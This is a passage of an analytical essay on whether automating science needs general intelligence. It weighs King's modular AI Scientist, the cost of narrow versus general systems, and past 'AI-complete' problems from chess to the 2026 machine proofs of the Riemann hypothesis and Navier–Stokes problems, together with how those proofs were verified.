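King describes an AI Scientist as a federation of interacting modules and lists thirteen main components, including a scientific memory, a generator of questions and hypotheses, logical reasoners, controls for laboratory equipment, critics and a safety governor. He thinks the remaining problem is integrating them.

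If each of the thirteen components worked properly 95% of the time, and a mistake in any of them spoiled the result, the whole system would succeed about 51% of the time (0.95¹³). At 99%, it would succeed about 88% of the time. Making each component more reliable could therefore achieve a lot without any increase in generality.

Some integration failures involve more than unreliable parts. King gives the examples of software that mistranslates a sound experimental design for an instrument, a robot that receives the right command but fails physically, and a statistical analysis that is correct but answers the wrong question. A routine check could catch the first two. Catching the third requires knowing what the question was and why anyone asked it, which the statistics module need not know. If integration includes catching mistakes of that kind, it requires some of the research judgment that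 the components were supposed to supply.

King's own account also suggests that more than integration remains to be done. He writes that present systems rarely invent new experimental technologies, rebuild their concepts or decide for themselves which problems are important, and that human scientists are still better at recognising important questions. He says that more autonomous systems will also have to tell a failed theory from a failed experiment. Better integration would not provide these abilities, because the components lack them.

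His six levels of autonomy, numbered 0 to 5, clarify the difference. At level 3, a system runs a closed loop of experiments on a question that people have defined. At level 4, it sets its own sub-questions within a broad field, and at level 5 it finds important problems and creates new concepts without human help. Better integration could plausibly bring many current systems to level 3. Level 5 requires something that no component on the market does well, and it is the only level that would leave people with no part in the research.

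### Necessary, or only the cheapest route

Builders of research systems keep choosing general models, perhaps only because general training is the cheapest way to get the abilities they need. Their choice therefore doesn't establish that research requires general intelligence. Similarly, a washing machine usually contains a small processor that could run any program if it had enough memory, although washing clothes doesn't require a universal computer. Manufacturers use these processors because general-purpose chips are cheap and an engineer can change the program without redesigning the circuit.

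Costs could explain the choice in AI too. Suppose a narrow system costs £10 million to train, a general model costs £1 billion, and a research pipeline has twelve roles. Twelve narrow systems would cost £120 million. If the general model's owner spreads its cost over a thousand uses, the pipeline's share is £1 million. Cost would then favour the general model even if the narrow systems could do the research just as well.

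Ngo's argument about shared faculties predicts that unified systems will outcompete collections of services. So far they mostly have, but a collection might still be able to do the work. His point about tasks that do not divide goes further, because a task that cannot be split among bounded systems needs a less bounded system.

To show that general intelligence is necessary, someone would have to seriously try to fill every role with a narrow system and find a role that no such system could fill. Hardly anyone has a commercial reason to try. Older programs such as Adam ran the full cycle of hypothesis and experiment without a general model, but only in a space that people had defined. More recently, the small models that learned to predict citations suggest that some roles could be filled by less general systems than those now used. But these models had general language training, so they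 are a poor test of whether a system could do without it.

A general model might also be needed to build a collection of specialised systems but not to run it. The model could produce the training examples for a narrow system in each role and then be switched off. The narrow systems would continue the research until they met a task that none of them could do, and someone would then have to turn the general model back on or bring in a person. A settled branch of chemistry might go for years without needing either. In machine learning, where methods change every few months, the general model would probably be needed again almost immediately.

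## What happened to earlier problems called AI-complete

Hardly anyone has tried to fill every research role with a narrow system, but engineers have spent decades building narrow systems for other problems that experts thought would require general intelligence. Machines can now solve several of these problems, at least in part. A problem was not AI-complete if the machine that solved it could do little else. When the machine could do much more, the problem may have been AI-complete, but a narrower machine might also have solved it.

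### Chess

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached "the core of human intellectual endeavor". Chess has far too many lines of play to try them all, so they expected a machine to need the selective judgment that people use. Douglas Hofstadter went further in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), guessing that a program able to beat anyone at chess would be generally intelligent and might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry.

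Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 mostly by searching. A typical position allows about 35 moves, so looking twelve moves ahead (six by each player) means considering about 35¹², or 3 × 10¹⁸, positions. At Deep Blue's speed of roughly 200 million positions a second, that would take more than 500 years. But a program can stop examining a move as soon as it finds a reply that refutes it. In the best case this cuts the number to about 2 × 35⁶, or 3.7 billion, which takes under twenty seconds. Deep Blue also needed rules for scoring the positions at the end of each line, which grandmasters helped develop.

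Deep Blue could not play draughts or discuss poetry. Yampolskiy notes that by 2012 chess programs dominated every human player. AlphaZero later learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, but its makers trained it separately for each game. Of the five problems discussed here, chess is the clearest case of a bounded system doing what people thought only a general one could do.

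### Machine translation

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, one of the first full-time researchers on machine translation, argued in 1960 that fully automatic, high-quality translation was not feasible. His example was a boy who looks for his toy box and finds it in the pen. A reader knows that this "pen" is a child's enclosure, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel thought a program would need something like a universal encyclopedia to work this out, and he dismissed that idea as fantasy. The 1992 encyclopedia entry that Yampolskiy quotes on vision also says that a complete language system would be a complete intelligent system, since language requires encyclopedic knowledge.

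Engineers built translation systems without the encyclopedia. In its early years, Google Translate chose phrases based on how often they matched in documents that people had already translated. Millions of people found it useful, although it made many mistakes of the kind Bar-Hillel described and could only translate.

In 2017 researchers at Google designed a new kind of neural network, the transformer, and tested it mainly on translation. Developers then trained transformers to predict text of every kind, which produced today's language models. These can translate although nobody built them specifically for it. In 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the best systems in most language pairs at WMT, machine translation's annual contest, but the organisers still wrote in their report's title that the problem was not solved. Models have improved a lot since, but they remain weakest in languages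 with little written text to learn from.

Bar-Hillel was wrong about feasibility, but he may have been right that translation requires encyclopedic knowledge. Language models handle ambiguous words much better than earlier systems did, apparently because they have learned a great deal about things like pens and boxes from ordinary text. His own example sentence is no longer a fair test because it is famous enough to appear in that text.

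### Image understanding

The Jargon File lists vision first among its examples of AI-complete problems. In 2012 Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, used a photograph to explain why vision seemed so hard. In it, Barack Obama secretly presses his foot on a scale while another man weighs himself. To understand why the bystanders are smiling, a viewer has to know how scales work, that people worry about their weight, that the man cannot see the foot, and that presidents do not usually do this. Karpathy thought computers were very far from understanding such a picture.

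Programs improved quickly at labelling photographs. In the ImageNet contest, a program gets five guesses at which of 1,000 categories a photograph belongs to. The best entry was wrong 15.3% of the time in 2012 and 3.6% of the time in 2015. Karpathy took the test after practising on 500 images and was wrong 5.1% of the time. Programs also learned to read the distorted words that von Ahn and colleagues had used to tell people from programs. In 2014 Google reported that a network built to read house numbers in street photographs could read the hardest of these words 99.8% of the time.

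These networks were narrow systems. Engineers could retrain one to sort medical scans, but it could not explain why a person in a photograph was smiling. General models that take both images and text can now explain jokes in photographs. So narrow systems handled the narrow version of the problem, and general models handle the broad version, to the extent that machines do it at all. This fits Stuart Shapiro's remark about how broadly one defines "interpreting".

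### Programming

In 2012 Yampolskiy could write that no program could program outside strictly restricted domains. Besides his proof that programming is AI-hard, he had a practical reason to expect difficulty, because students fill in unstated requirements with common sense from their culture.

General language models, usually with extra training on programming, now write much of the world's new code, including about 80% of Anthropic's by the company's own count. METR's more independent estimate is that Claude Mythos Preview can complete, about half the time, tasks that take human experts at least 16 hours, most of them in software. That failure rate would be poor for a human programmer, so programming is only partly solved.

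The largest example is a program of 17 million lines that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced with Claude and released in November 2026. It is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. The program meets its formal specification exactly, but tidiness is one of the unstated requirements that Yampolskiy had in mind. According to the Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge admitted that the program "is full of garbage" and that he should have cleaned it up first.

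### Research mathematics

Alpöge's program proves the Riemann hypothesis, which people outside mathematics had come to treat as a test of advanced AI. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a machine that turns the solar system into computing hardware to prove it. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave a more substantial reason to think the problem was hard. In a March 2026 interview that Williams quotes, he said mathematicians were fairly sure a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had linked.

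The run of results that led to it began in May 2026, when an OpenAI language model settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known geometry problem. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. It is one of seven Millennium Prize problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), the company credited the solution to 10,000 agents working for 88 hours.

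On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results. The International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and that the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Even if every manuscript dealt with a different problem, OpenAI found something worth publishing for only about 18% of the problems.

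### How much of the mathematics people have checked

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). It also revised 14 others (Mint, *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*). Many of the manuscripts came with Lean versions, and OpenAI acknowledged that proofs without one might contain errors. The mathematicians it had consulted about the release had not endorsed the findings.

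A Lean check shows that a problem has been solved only if the code states the problem correctly. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean code for Navier–Stokes does not correspond to the accompanying paper, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code probably does solve the problem, in which case the model may have found two different proofs.

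On 26 October OpenAI claimed to have solved half of another Millennium problem by proving that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists accepted the proof two weeks later, after confirming that its million lines of Lean matched the problem. They did not claim to understand the 1,147-page version in ordinary language, which OpenAI had not published. The proof builds on work from the 1980s by Tadeusz Balaban. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s, which would suggest that mathematicians were short of labour more than of ideas.

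The Riemann proof has had the most thorough check. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the day after its release, on four grounds:

1. The statement of the hypothesis comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had already vetted it.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same exported proof.
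3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

An error would now have to escape every checker. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, said he was 98 or 99% confident. By contrast, the Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that outsiders had not yet checked a stronger Navier–Stokes result, which Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced on the same day.

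### What the mathematical models could do besides mathematics

Claude is a general language model, and OpenAI's results also came from a model that it did not present as a specialist in mathematics. But the versions that did the work were internal, so outsiders could not test what else they could do. Williams raises the possibility that a model could prove the Riemann hypothesis and still struggle to plan a wedding, because that ability might not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding.

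Even in mathematics, people did some of the work. In the account the Hindustan Times summarises, Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps that he has not yet mastered. At OpenAI, people decided which problems to pose and which answers were significant. So people still largely chose what to work on, as they have in most automated research so far.

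Nobody can yet say whether Claude invented the new mathematics that Tao expected, because the code is too long and rough for anyone to have extracted its ideas. Alpöge thinks the hypothesis "should be easy" and that most of his argument will turn out to be unnecessary. If he is right, the proof took less invention than its reputation suggested.

### Two lessons from the five problems

People who think science is bounded can point out that experts have been poor judges of what takes general intelligence. They usually reasoned from how people do a task, but Deep Blue played chess differently from people. Experts have also misjudged how long problems would stay unsolved. In August 2026, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said that the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. The certified proof came three months later.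 Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year.

The other lesson supports the idea of AI-completeness. For decades, specialised systems did poorly at harder forms of translation, explaining photographs, programming and research mathematics. Then, within a few years, one family of models became able to do all of them, as well as summarise contracts and write poems. A shared general ability would explain this pattern, which would be something of a coincidence if the tasks required unrelated skills.

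The same models still lack some human abilities, however. Kirgis and colleagues' agents did all the engineering for two research projects but showed poor judgment throughout. If such models are not generally intelligent, then mathematical proof and much programming do not require general intelligence. Chen and his co-authors say instead that the models are already generally intelligent. In that case these problems may well be AI-complete, but general intelligence is evidently not enough to do all of science.

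The order of events in mathematics also does not show that a general system was needed. In 2024, two specialised programs from Google DeepMind reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. General language models reached gold a year later. Specialised programs might have reached gold too if developers had continued to invest in them as heavily.

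### The AI effect

Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, observed that people stop treating a problem as evidence of intelligence once a machine has solved it, a tendency known as the AI effect. Hofstadter quoted a shorter version, which he called Tesler's theorem, that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. Defenders of AI-completeness can use the AI effect to question the record of failed claims. If people always decide afterwards that a solved problem never needed intelligence, that record will grow whether or not the claims were false.

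This is a good objection to some uses of the record but not to the case of chess. Whether Deep Blue was intelligent depends partly on what the word means, but Hofstadter made a definite prediction that a program able to beat anyone at chess would also be able to do other things. That prediction was wrong, because Deep Blue could only play chess.

Standards can also become easier to meet. Solving vision once meant seeing as well as a person does, but in the ImageNet contest it came to mean choosing among 1,000 labels for an image. Anyone who uses ImageNet results to refute the claim that vision is AI-complete is relying on that change.

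A similar argument has begun over the Riemann proof. The Association for Human Mathematics complains in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the announcement puts technical validity above understanding, and that nobody can reasonably claim to understand the proof. Tao had said eight months earlier, before the result, that mathematicians prize such problems partly for the new mathematics they should require. The complaint is therefore not an example of the AI effect, because mathematicians did not adopt a new standard after a machine had met the old one.

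The same test applies to people who are unimpressed by the proof. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, wrote that the Riemann hypothesis was the one mathematical result people had named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. People who agreed with him beforehand would need a better reason to change their minds than that a machine has now proved it.

The Clay Mathematics Institute has no earlier standard for deciding whether Alpöge should receive the prize. It has not made a decision, and its president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules date from before AI, according to the International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

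### Five cases as a base rate

The rate at which claims of AI-completeness failed in the five cases depends on what counts as a failure. The 95% confidence intervals below treat the cases as a random sample, which they are not, so the rate may not apply to science.

| Way of counting | Solved by a bounded system | Share | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole problems only (chess) | 1 of 5 | 20% | 0.5–72% |
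| Also the narrow versions of translation and vision | 3 of 5 | 60% | 15–95% |
| One case for each kind of solver (chess programs, image classifiers, language models) | 2 of 3 | 67% | 9–99% |

The last row may be the fairest, because translation, programming and mathematics all gave way to the same technology and so are hardly independent cases. On any of the three counts, the interval is too wide to be of much use.

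Machines can now solve all five of these problems at least partly, so the sample leaves out the problems most likely to need general intelligence, which are those machines still cannot solve. A better sample would start from a list made before the results were known. Yampolskiy's 2012 list of probable AI-complete problems includes speech understanding and choosing the right sense of a word, which machines now do well, but also foreign policy, which no machine conducts. Other cases, such as self-driving cars, would support the bounded view. In 2022 Elon Musk said that self-driving cars required solving AI for the real world, but Waymo's driverless taxis were already carrying passengers in Phoenix, using software that can only drive.

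The five claims also differ. Newell, Shaw and Simon made their claim about chess decades before anyone used the term "AI-complete", and Yampolskiy's rule of thumb excludes chess. His definition requires that humans can solve the problem, and the Riemann hypothesis was not known to meet that requirement. Humans may turn out to be able to solve it, since mathematicians are still checking a 900-page proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI.

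Science includes mathematics and a good deal of programming, so it can't be easier to automate than they are. Even a reliable failure rate for claims that parts of science are AI-complete would therefore overstate the chance that the same claim about science as a whole is wrong.
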